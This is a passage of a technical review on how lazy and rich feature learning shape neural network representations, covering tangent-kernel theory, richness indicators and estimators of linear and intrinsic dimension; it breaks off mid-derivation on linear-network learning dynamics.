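# Geometric measures of neural network representations and what they reveal about feature learning

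## Lazy and rich learning, and what identifying them requires

Feature learning is the change that training causes in a neural network's internal representations. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, most of them weights that multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. Training usually uses gradient descent, an algorithm that repeatedly computes how the error on the training data responds to a small change in each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Researchers call it lazy learning when a network reaches a low error with its inner layers almost unchanged from the start of training, and rich learning when it does so by reorganising those layers around the task.

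Lazy and rich networks can fit the same data equally well, so training error does not show which kind of learning took place. Researchers have looked for the difference in the geometry of the representations, including the number of dimensions they fill, how easily the classes separate, and how closely the features match the outputs. Whether such a measurement identifies the kind of learning depends on how "lazy" and "rich" are defined and on what else could have produced the same geometry.

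### Representations, readouts and features

Most networks end in a linear layer, which gives a natural place to divide them. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, write the network as

f(x) = W φ(x)

Here the representation φ(x) is the vector of activations that the earlier layers produce for an input x. The readout W is the matrix that maps this vector to the output. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), φ(x) is the activity of the second-to-last layer. In a transformer, φ(x) is the final hidden state at one position, typically the last, and W converts it into a score for each possible answer.

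"Feature" has no settled definition. It often means one coordinate of φ, or one direction in the space of representations, treated as a function of the input. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses it more loosely, for any measurable property of the input that patterns of activity represent. In the kernel theory described below, a feature is the derivative of the output with respect to one parameter. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls the definition of feature learning "much debated". It reports agreement that, at minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must change from their values at initialisation, the setting of the weights (usually random) from which training starts.

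### The linear approximation and the tangent kernel

Write θ for all the parameters together and θ₀ for their initial values. Near θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the network:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f is taken with respect to the parameters. The approximation is linear in the parameters, though it can remain highly nonlinear in x. It amounts to a linear regression whose features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), depend on the initial weights and never change. Its training depends on the inputs only through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which gives the similarity between two inputs as the inner product of their gradients:

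K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The NTK, K(x, x′), is large when a training step on x′ also changes the output at x. Every network stays close to its linear approximation for the first few steps. In the lazy regime, it stays close until training stops, and the kernel stays nearly constant when recomputed with the current weights. In the rich regime, the features change enough for the approximation to fail. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), a study of linear networks, defines learning as lazy when the NTK is constant and rich when it is not.

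Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that laziness comes from the scale of a model's output and is not peculiar to very large networks, where theorists first encountered it. If a model's initial output is zero and its output is multiplied by a factor α, the parameters need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by a fixed amount. The linear term of the Taylor expansion then contributes α × 1/α, which is of order 1, while the curvature term contributes α × 1/α², which is of order 1/α. As α grows, the linear term accounts for nearly all of the change in output. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time and with the loss divided by α² to keep the pace comparable, the parameters travel a distance of order 1/α and the output differs from the linearised model's by the same order. The initial output must be zero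 because α would otherwise magnify the initial error. Experimenters usually arrange this by subtracting the initial output from the model.

The argument is not specific to neural networks. Wide networks become lazy because the standard initialization, which scales weights by one over the square root of the width, has the same effect as a large α. Simon and colleagues explain that scaling the last layer by one over the width instead forces the hidden layers to change, which restores feature learning even at infinite width.

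### An example with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one weight u before the representation and one weight v after it. With an output scale a, initial weights u = v = 1 and the initial output subtracted, it is

f(x) = a·u·v·x − a·x = a(uv − 1)x

The representation of x is ux, and v is the readout. Suppose the only training point is x = 1, with target 1. Training ends when a(uv − 1) = 1, that is, when uv = 1 + 1/a.

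The derivatives of the output with respect to u and v are avx and aux, so the tangent kernel is K(x, x′) = a²(u² + v²)xx′. The two weights start equal and receive equal gradients, so they stay equal, and the kernel simplifies to 2a²uv·xx′. The kernel therefore grows by the same factor as uv.

With a = 10, the network is lazy to a good approximation. The product uv only has to reach 1.1, so each weight rises from 1 to about 1.049 and the kernel grows by 10%. The linear approximation predicts final weights of 1.05, which would make the real network output 1.025, close to the target. With a = 0.1, the network is rich. The product must reach 11, so each weight rises to about 3.32 and the kernel ends at eleven times its initial size. The linear approximation predicts weights of 6, which would make the real network output 3.5.

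After training, both networks compute f(x) = x for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Only their weights, kernel or representation can show how they learned.

The kernel can also change without the representation changing, and vice versa. For a linear network with two layers of weights, *From Lazy to Rich* writes the NTK as a sum of two parts. One contains the inner products between the representations of the inputs, and the other contains the readout weights and the inner products between the raw inputs. In the example, these parts are the u² and the v² in the kernel. Changing the readout can therefore change the kernel while the representation stays fixed. Conversely, if we freeze v at 1 and train only u, the network is exactly linear in its one trainable weight, so its kernel never changes, but with a = 0.1 the representation ux still grows elevenfold.

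### How experimenters set richness

Testing a measure of richness requires networks whose richness is known in advance. The most direct way to control richness is to change the output scale, α. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to match the output of one with three. At α = 0.1, the larger network's weights grew and turned toward the directions of the three target neurons. The loss also fell at α = 30, but the weights hardly moved.

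Increasing the initial weights has a similar effect to increasing the output scale. If multiplying all of a network's weights by λ multiplies its output by λ^q, then making the initial weights λ times larger acts like making the output scale λ^q times larger, provided that the initial output stays under control. In the two-weight example q is 2, so doubling both initial weights has the same effect as quadrupling a. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) obtains rich learning by using small initial weights. The balance between layers also matters. According to *Get rich quick* (2024), a strong imbalance in one direction keeps the kernel fixed, while the opposite imbalance delays rich learning until the learned weights turn toward their final direction.

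A third control is the scale of the targets. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) divides the targets by α, so the network has to change less to fit them and trains more lazily. In the example, a target of 1/α requires uv = 1 + 1/(aα), the same value as an output scale α times as large.

Experimenters can also give each layer its own learning rate. Freezing u in the example fixes the representation at any output scale. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows how these choices interact in wide networks. Karkada requires that the output change at a rate independent of width, that every layer's change help lower the loss, and that no layer be effectively frozen. These requirements leave one free parameter, an exponent r. Each training step changes the hidden representation by an amount proportional to n^r, where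 n is the width, and the representation itself has a length proportional to √n. Its relative change therefore vanishes as the network widens if r = 0, which is the lazy limit, and stays of order one if r = 1/2. At finite width, the behaviour varies smoothly between these extremes. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also treats the regimes as a continuum, and finds tasks on which an intermediate setting generalises best.

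Papers define scale factors in opposite directions, sometimes using the same letter, so readers need to know a paper's convention to interpret a plot against its scale factor. A larger α means lazier training for Chizat and colleagues and for Nam and colleagues. Chou and colleagues use an inverse scale factor, so larger values mean richer training. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) divides the output by γ, so training is lazy when γ is small. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) and *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) also place the lazy regime at small values of their γ parameters. Karkada warns that Yang and Hu (2021) define r in the reverse direction.

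### The usual indicators

Before turning to geometry, researchers judged richness mainly by how far the network had moved. Relative weight change compares the weights W_t at time t with the initial weights W₀:

‖W_t − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Relative kernel change applies the same formula to the NTK, evaluated on a fixed set of inputs. It closely follows the definition of the lazy regime, but Nam and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it requires too much computation to be practical, even for vision networks of moderate size. They instead used the kernel of the last-layer features, φ(x)·φ(x′), which measures only the representation.

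Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two similarity matrices K and L over the same n inputs. Let H be the matrix that subtracts the average from each column. Then

CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √( tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH) )

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For similarity matrices of this kind the score runs from 0 to 1, and it ignores overall scale. Researchers use it in two ways. One minus the CKA between the initial and the current kernel measures how much the pattern of similarities has changed. The CKA between a kernel and the label matrix yyᵀ measures how well the similarities match the classes. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, an entry of yyᵀ is +1 for a pair from the same class and −1 for a pair from different classes, so the score rises when inputs of one class lie closer to each other than to the rest.

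These indicators can behave differently from one another in the two-weight network. The values below compare the start and end of training, and hold for any set of several different inputs.

| Indicator | a = 10 (lazy) | a = 0.1 (rich) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| Relative kernel change | 0.1 | 10 |
| One minus CKA, initial to final kernel | 0 | 0 |
| Change in CKA between kernel and labels | 0 | 0 |

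The kernel grows without changing shape, so CKA, which ignores overall scale, does not detect the change. Counting dimensions, as with the participation ratio, would not detect the difference either, since the representation has one dimension throughout. *Get rich quick* separates the corresponding parts of the kernel's change in a larger model, where one part comes from the magnitude of the learned weights and another from their direction.

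### Two meanings of feature learning

The indicators above describe dynamics, meaning whether the features moved and whether they moved in a way that a linear model could not reproduce. Many researchers instead use "feature learning" to mean that the representation became more useful. Nam and colleagues distinguish these two meanings as the dynamical perspective and the representation perspective. Göring and colleagues make the same distinction between the strength of feature learning and the quality of the features. They define quality as the test error of the network's NTK predictor minus the test error of the network itself.

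Usefulness is commonly assessed with a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. The probe's accuracy shows what a linear readout could extract, regardless of how the network's own readout performs. Chou and colleagues compare the probe's accuracy with the network's because a gap between them points to a badly adjusted readout. High probe accuracy does not show that training produced the useful features. For example, Chizat and colleagues list a linear method on random features that reaches 84.2% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

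Strength and quality often rise together. In the same comparison, two widened image networks, VGG-11 and a ResNet, reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy under standard training but only 61.7% and 56.7% when a scale factor of ten million made them lazy. Part of that gap arose because the linearised problem was numerically ill-conditioned, which also limited the lazy networks to 61.0% and 55.0% on their training data. The gap therefore overstates the benefit of the learned features.

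Rich learning can also hurt generalisation. Nam and colleagues trained an MLP on handwritten digits whose first ten pixels encoded the correct label during training and a random label during testing. The fully trained, rich network relied on the ten pixels and generalised poorly. A lazy network, in which only the last layer learned, used the whole image and generalised better.

Göring and colleagues tested the distinction by shuffling labels, which leaves nothing general to learn. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed about the same kernel change, measured as one minus CKA, with true labels as with shuffled ones. On synthetic "staircase" functions, which build complex terms out of simpler ones, true labels produced a larger kernel change once the training set reached about 3,000 examples. Rescaling the output with γ = 0.01 removed that difference but hardly affected the test error. These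 results are evidence against kernel change as a measure of quality, but weaker evidence against it as a measure of regime, because a network may well have to change its features a lot to memorise arbitrary labels.

### What a measure must do to identify a regime

Setting the regime and then measuring the geometry shows what rich training tends to produce. Inferring the regime from the geometry requires more evidence. Similarly, Nam and colleagues point out that small weights promote rich dynamics, but rich dynamics can also occur with large weights, so weight size is a poor sign of the regime.

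A measure of richness should at least rank networks correctly when their richness is already known. Several of the usual indicators fail to do this. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with small networks at five levels of richness. Test accuracy was nearly the same at all five. Weight change and NTK-label alignment tracked some of the differences early in training but later ranked the networks incorrectly, and representation-label alignment reversed the order in some conditions. Critical dimension, a quantity derived from manifold capacity, ranked the networks correctly throughout.

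Nam and colleagues found similar failures in three networks that all fitted their training data perfectly. They divided the targets by 0.2, 2 and 20, which gave networks ordered from richest to laziest. The similarity between the initial and final feature kernels was 0.068, 0.041 and 0.052, which makes the middle network look richest. A measure of how tightly each class clusters ranked the three in reverse order, while the group's own low-rank measure, D_LR, ranked them correctly. In both comparisons, the group running the test advocates the measure that succeeded, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

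Some measures hardly distinguish rich from lazy learning. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) reports that rich and lazy networks looked almost identical under standard methods of comparing representations, although the curved surfaces on which their representations lay had clearly different intrinsic geometry.

A measure of richness must also stay constant when nothing relevant changes. Nam and colleagues trained an MLP with a negligible learning rate and strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights toward zero at every step. After 200 epochs its training accuracy was 10.2%, about chance for ten digits. Yet the similarity of its feature kernel to the initial one had fallen from 1.0 to 0.20, and the squared size of its weights had fallen from about 3,100 to 0.00002. Anyone who took either drop as a sign of richness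 would wrongly conclude that the network had learned a great deal.

Identifying lazy or rich learning requires separating the structure that training added from the structure already present at initialisation. Weight change and kernel change measure how much training altered the network, but not how good its starting point was. Göring and colleagues note that a network can generalise well with minimal change if its initial kernel already encodes useful features. A probe accuracy, dimension or alignment score taken only after training mixes inherited structure with learned structure. Measuring the network at initialisation as well helps only if the measure ranks initial states correctly. When Chou and colleagues varied the dimension of the input clouds to make the initial representations better or worse for the task, the alignment of representation with labels ranked them in the wrong order.

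Finally, a measure's value should mean the same thing across tasks and architectures. This is the hardest requirement to check, because the known richness used as the standard is comparable only within each experiment. In the 2025 study by Chou and colleagues, an inverse scale factor of 1 marks the laziest of the two-layer networks, while in the image network VGG-11 a value of about 1 marks a regime so rich that its features transfer poorly to new classes. An experimenter can use the scale factor to rank networks by richness within either family, but not to compare networks across the two.

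## How the dimension of a representation is measured

The dimension of a set of representations can be linear or intrinsic. Linear dimension is the number of straight directions over which the representations spread. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point among them, even when they lie on a curved surface. Measuring either requires no labels, unlike the manifold dimension of capacity theory, which describes one class at a time. Researchers can therefore measure both in any layer at any stage of training. Training can change either one without changing the other, and a limited sample of inputs biases the usual estimates of both.

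### Counting directions of variance

Linear measures start from a covariance matrix. An experimenter passes n inputs through the network, records the representation φ(xᵢ) of each, and subtracts the average representation φ̄. The covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ) − φ̄)(φ(xᵢ) − φ̄)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the principal components, are perpendicular directions in the space of representations. Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along one of them. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

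The simplest count is the rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, point out that rounding error alone can change it dramatically. A common alternative is the number of principal components that together reach a chosen share of the total variance. For a share of 99%, this is the smallest k for which

λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ 0.99 Σᵢ λᵢ

The choice of the share of variance is arbitrary. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) gives 80% as a common threshold in neuroscience. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) uses 90% for image classifiers.

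Soft counts need no threshold. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Making one of the zero eigenvalues slightly positive raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

The effective rank uses each eigenvalue's share of the variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ:

ER = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when the variance is spread evenly. The effective rank also equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

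For the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 22, so the participation ratio is 64/22, or about 2.9. The eigenvalues' shares of the sum are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their entropy is 1.213, which gives an effective rank of about 3.4. The participation ratio is lower because squaring gives the large eigenvalues more weight. The gap widens when many small eigenvalues follow a large one, as in the right-hand column below.

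| Measure | Eigenvalues 4, 2, 1, 1 | One eigenvalue of 1, a hundred of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 3.4 | 20 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 3.8 | 89 |
| Components reaching 80% of variance | 3 | 61 |
| Components reaching 99% of variance | 4 | 99 |

In the right-hand spectrum, half of the variance lies along one direction and the rest is spread thinly over a hundred others. If training removed the variance in those hundred directions, every measure would fall to 1. Depending on the measure used, one paper could report a drop from 4 dimensions and another a drop from 99 for the same change in the same network.

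Both versions of effective rank in the table are called RankMe in the literature. Garrido and colleagues, who introduced the name and credit the formula to Roy and Vetterli (2007), compute the shares from the singular values of the representation matrix. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes them from the covariance eigenvalues. For centred data, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so their shares are more even and the effective rank is higher.

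The choice between eigenvalues and singular values can reverse a comparison. A representation with 30 equal eigenvalues has an effective rank of 30 in either version. The right-hand spectrum has an effective rank of 20 when computed from eigenvalues and 89 when computed from singular values, so it ranks below that representation in the first version and above it in the second. From here on, effective rank means the eigenvalue version unless a source uses the other.

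Subtracting the average also matters, and the RankMe formula of Garrido and colleagues does not include this step. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports that the hidden states for different prompts in the language model Pythia-6.9B have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. If vectors with that similarity have equal length, a common component holds about 80% of their squared length. Without centring, their participation ratio could not exceed about 1.6, however many directions they varied in around the average.

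Another way to summarise a spectrum is by how fast it decays. If the eigenvalues follow a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

then a plot of ln λᵢ against ln i is a straight line with slope −α. A small exponent α means slow decay and many directions in use. Li and colleagues found spectra of roughly this form in language models. They note that α does not change with the number of neurons, whereas effective rank does. The participation ratio also depends on that number when decay is slow. With α = 1, it is about 16 for 100 neurons and 34 for 1,000, while with α = 2 it is about 2.5 in both cases. The exponent is meaningful only if the power law holds, and Garrido and colleagues object that it fails for representations that have collapsed into a few directions.

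### Linear and intrinsic dimension

A curved line can fill many linear dimensions. Consider the closed curve whose point at angle t has the ten coordinates

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 5t, sin 5t)

If t is uniformly distributed, every coordinate has variance 1/2 and no two coordinates are correlated. All ten eigenvalues are therefore equal, the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 10, and reaching 99% of the variance takes all ten components. Yet t alone determines each point on the curve, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1.

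Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a similar structure in the brain. The activity of a population of mouse neurons formed a ring, and position on the ring encoded the direction of the animal's head. The ring was twisted like an elastic band, so its linear dimension was much larger than one.

Trained image classifiers also have curved representations. In the last hidden layer of the network VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to explain 90% of the variance, but estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18. To check that curvature caused the gap, they generated Gaussian data with the same covariance. The estimated intrinsic dimension of this synthetic data was far higher and kept growing with the number of points, while that of the real representations stayed low and stable.

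Two sets of points can also have identical spectra but different intrinsic dimensions. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, compare points spread uniformly around a unit circle with a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud that has variance 1/2 in every direction. Both have covariance eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/2, so any measure based on covariance gives them the same value. The participation ratio and the effective rank, for example, are 2 for both sets. The intrinsic dimension is 1 for the circle and 2 for the cloud.

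Dong and colleagues found that RankMe can detect a collapse in a network's representations but miss further compression. They studied networks that predict several continuous outputs. In these networks, the last-layer representations can concentrate near a linear subspace with as many dimensions as there are outputs, a state called neural regression collapse. They trained networks to imitate a simulated running robot from images, and varied the weight decay. Networks with little or no weight decay had a RankMe of 70 to 77 and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 10. At the four strongest settings, RankMe stayed between 3.16 and 3.63 while intrinsic dimension fell from 6.43 to 3.76.

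The first of those four networks had an intrinsic dimension of 6.43 but a RankMe of 3.54. A soft count can be lower than the intrinsic dimension because it discounts directions with little variance. For example, a flat sheet 100 times as long as it is wide has two intrinsic dimensions, but its participation ratio is barely above 1.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The usual estimators exploit the fact that the volume of a ball of radius r grows in proportion to r^d in d dimensions. TwoNN, which Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Let μ = r₂/r₁, and suppose that the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely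 to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, μ^(−d). The proportion of points whose ratio is at most μ is therefore

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

The density has cancelled out. Half of all points should have a ratio above 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Taking logarithms gives

−ln(1 − F(μ)) = d ln μ

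so the dimension is the slope of a straight line. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the distances from every point to its two nearest neighbours.
2. Divide the larger distance by the smaller to get μ.
3. Sort the n ratios and assign the value F = i/n to the i-th smallest.
4. Discard the largest 10% of the ratios.
5. Plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ for the others and fit a line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate.

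Discarding the largest ratios protects the fit from outliers. On a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme points, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 after discarding the largest tenth. On a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, they estimated 2.01 either way.

The maximum likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel uses k neighbours instead of two. If Tⱼ(x) is the distance from x to its j-th neighbour, the estimate d̂(x) satisfies

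1/d̂(x) = (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ ln(Tₖ(x)/Tⱼ(x)), for j from 1 to k − 1

The experimenter then averages over all points. With k = 2, the formula uses the same ratio as TwoNN. A larger k makes the estimate steadier but requires the density to be constant over a wider area. Dong and colleagues applied both methods, and a third based on topology, to the same sets of networks. The other two methods differed from TwoNN by 0.25 to 0.50 on average, which is small next to the range of 4.5 to 6.3 between networks. This makes the choice of estimator less of a concern, but TwoNN and maximum likelihood share assumptions, so both can be wrong in the same way.

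One source of error is scale. Facco and colleagues sampled 50,000 points from a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the expected dimension of 2. In larger samples, neighbours were closer together, so the noise accounted for more of the distance between them and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant.

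Estimates are also too low when the true dimension is high. Ansuini and colleagues treat any value above about 20 as a lower bound. Schulte and Rügamer tested both estimators on samples of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that the shortfall grew steeply as the dimension increased.

### How a small sample lowers the participation ratio

The participation ratio has a sampling bias of its own, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, analysed and corrected. A simplified case shows where it comes from. Let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product between the centred representations of inputs i and j. The participation ratio is also equal to

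PR = (Σᵢ Kᵢᵢ)² / Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²

Suppose that every representation has length 1, so that Kᵢᵢ = 1, and let γ be the true participation ratio over infinitely many inputs. For two different inputs, Kᵢⱼ² then averages 1/γ. In a sample of P inputs, the denominator contains P(P − 1) pairs of different inputs, each contributing 1/γ on average. It also contains P pairs that match an input with itself, each contributing 1. These self-pairs make up a negligible share of an infinite sample but can dominate a small one. They inflate the denominator and lower the result:

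1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/γ

Sampling only some of the neurons has the same effect. With P inputs and Q neurons, Chun and colleagues derive

1/PR_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

where PR_naive is the value computed directly from the sample. The approximation assumes that the representations have similar lengths, that the neurons have similar overall activity, and that P, Q and γ are all large. If the true value is 100 and the experimenter uses 200 inputs and 200 neurons, the right-hand side is 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the measured value is 50.

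Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging the products in the numerator and denominator only over different inputs and different neurons. Each average is then unbiased. Their ratio is still slightly biased, but the group found this bias negligible unless the sample was very small. In a simulation with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. For the same true dimension, with 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the approximation above gives an uncorrected estimate of about 29.

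An experimenter can record every neuron of an artificial network, so the dimension estimate usually needs correcting only for the sampling of inputs. Chun and colleagues confirmed this on the language model Llama 3, with 4,096 neurons per layer and up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting only for inputs worked as well as correcting for both inputs and neurons, while correcting only for neurons was no better than the naive estimate.

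The bias compresses differences between networks. With 200 inputs and 200 neurons, true dimensions of 100 and 400 are measured as 50 and 80. Measuring both networks with the same numbers of inputs and neurons preserves their order, but using different numbers can reverse it. For example, with every neuron recorded, a network with a true dimension of 100 measures about 91 on 1,000 inputs, while one with a true dimension of 150 measures about 86 on 200 inputs.

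### Why intrinsic dimension cannot rise from layer to layer

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to the layers of 14 image classifiers and found that the estimated dimension rose in the early layers, peaked, and fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer, measured on images from all categories, it was between about 12 and 25, and networks with lower values made fewer errors on test images (r = 0.94). Later studies found similar curves in transformers, and many researchers took them to mean that networks first expand and then compress their representations.

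Schulte and Rügamer proved that the true intrinsic dimension cannot follow such a curve. They use the pointwise dimension, which both TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator aim to measure. Let m(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = lim ln m(r) / ln r, as r → 0

On a surface, m(r) shrinks in proportion to r², so d(x) = 2. The theorem applies to any layer that is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, the distance between two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. Every point within r of x therefore maps to a point within Lr of the output y, so the ball of radius Lr around y holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. As r goes to 0, the effect of L vanishes and the probability around y shrinks no faster than the probability around x, so the dimension at y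 cannot be higher than at x.

Linear and convolutional layers, common activation functions, pooling, residual connections and normalisation are all Lipschitz. Operations with sudden jumps, such as routing a signal to the k most active units, are not Lipschitz. Standard self-attention, which combines information across positions in a transformer, is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. The result also holds when each class lies on a separate surface. Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of single classes in ResNet-34 and still found the early rise.

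Language models are an extreme case of the difference between true and estimated intrinsic dimension. Their prompts are finite sequences from a finite vocabulary, so the set of possible representations in each layer is countable and therefore has dimension zero. The estimates, however, are positive and vary with depth.

Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not indicate the underlying dimension, even in relative terms. The theorem supports this for the rise, but it does not show that the later fall is an artefact. It also concerns the limit as distances shrink to zero, whereas Facco and colleagues wanted to count the directions that matter at a chosen scale. For a vibrating molecule, they called the limiting value irrelevant in practice, because most of the possible movements are tiny. A TwoNN curve can therefore reflect a real change at the spacing of the sampled points even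 if the true dimension stays the same. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) also distinguishes the estimator's behaviour from the representation's dimension when interpreting such curves.

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the rise in three language models. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratio towards 1. For example, if the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours grow from 1 and 1.5 to 11 and 11.5, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.045, and the dimension implied by that point rises from about 2.5 to 22. Layer width was constant, so it could not explain the growth, and the average cosine similarity hardly changed. The representations became longer, but in convolutional networks they mostly became shorter. Rescaling every distance by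 the same factor also leaves the ratios unchanged.

The closest match was the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. It rose and fell with the TwoNN-style estimates in both language models and image networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the TwoNN-style curves reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. Their evidence is that the curves are similar, but the circle and the Gaussian cloud show that the two quantities are not equivalent in general. Ansuini and colleagues also found a difference between linear and TwoNN estimates in VGG-16, where training changed the TwoNN profile from nearly flat to humped but left the profile of the 90% component count similar.

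An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues gives more direct evidence of one cause of the early rise. A small network trained on handwritten digits showed no such rise. The group then added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for every pixel. The estimated dimension of the inputs fell from about 13 to about 3, even though the images now had an additional way to vary. A network trained on these images showed the hump. The added brightness had stretched the data so far in one direction that it dominated the distances between neighbours. Once the early layers removed this variation, the other directions affected the estimate again. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains the effect in general terms. Multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor reduces the measured dimension to one, whatever the true dimension is.

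### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not limit the participation ratio or the effective rank, which can rise from one layer to the next. For example, two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1 have a participation ratio of about 1.02. A linear layer that divides the first coordinate by 10 makes the variances equal and raises the participation ratio to 2, although the intrinsic dimension stays at 2. Bending a straight line into a curve also adds linear dimensions. The theorem is therefore consistent with Chun and colleagues' finding that the participation ratio in Llama 3 increases towards the middle layers and then decreases.

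The theorem compares a layer's output with its input under fixed weights, so it also does not determine how a layer's dimension changes during training. The layer before training and the layer after training are two different functions of the data, and neither has to be a Lipschitz function of the other. If the initial weights ignore one coordinate of the input and training makes the layer use it, the layer's true dimension can rise, limited only by the dimension of the data.

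Comparisons of this kind matter most for identifying what a network learned, and the theorem does not contradict the reported results. In VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues found that training raised the estimate in the middle layers and lowered it in the last hidden layer. In the small digit network, training on shuffled labels made the estimate rise through the second half of the layers instead of falling. But the estimators have the same weaknesses here as in comparisons between layers. If training shrinks a direction that dominated the distances between points, the estimate can rise even though the true dimension stays the same. In a language model, where the true dimension is always zero, any change in the estimate during training reflects the spacing of the sampled points.

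## Linear networks, where the learned geometry can be calculated

In a linear network with two layers of weights, theorists can calculate the covariance of the representation exactly, so they don't need to estimate the representation's dimension from a sample. The calculation explains why researchers expect rich learning to lower the dimension. It also shows that the dimension does not change on some tasks, and that some lazy networks look more compressed than rich ones.

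### The covariance of the hidden layer

The network is

f(x) = W₂W₁x

Here W₁x is the representation and W₂ is the readout. Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning they have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. The covariance matrix of the representation is then W₁W₁ᵀ, so any unevenness in its spectrum comes from the weights.

With whitened inputs and a squared-error loss, the best linear map from inputs to targets is the matrix of correlations between them. A singular value decomposition splits this map into modes. Each mode has an input direction v, an output direction u and a singular value s, and the map sends v to u, scaled by s. The input directions of different modes are perpendicular, as are their output directions.

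Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of this network for initial weights that route each mode through its own hidden direction. Let a be the strength of the connection from v to that hidden direction, and b the strength of the connection from there to u. The network multiplies the mode by ab, and gradient descent with very small steps follows

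τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

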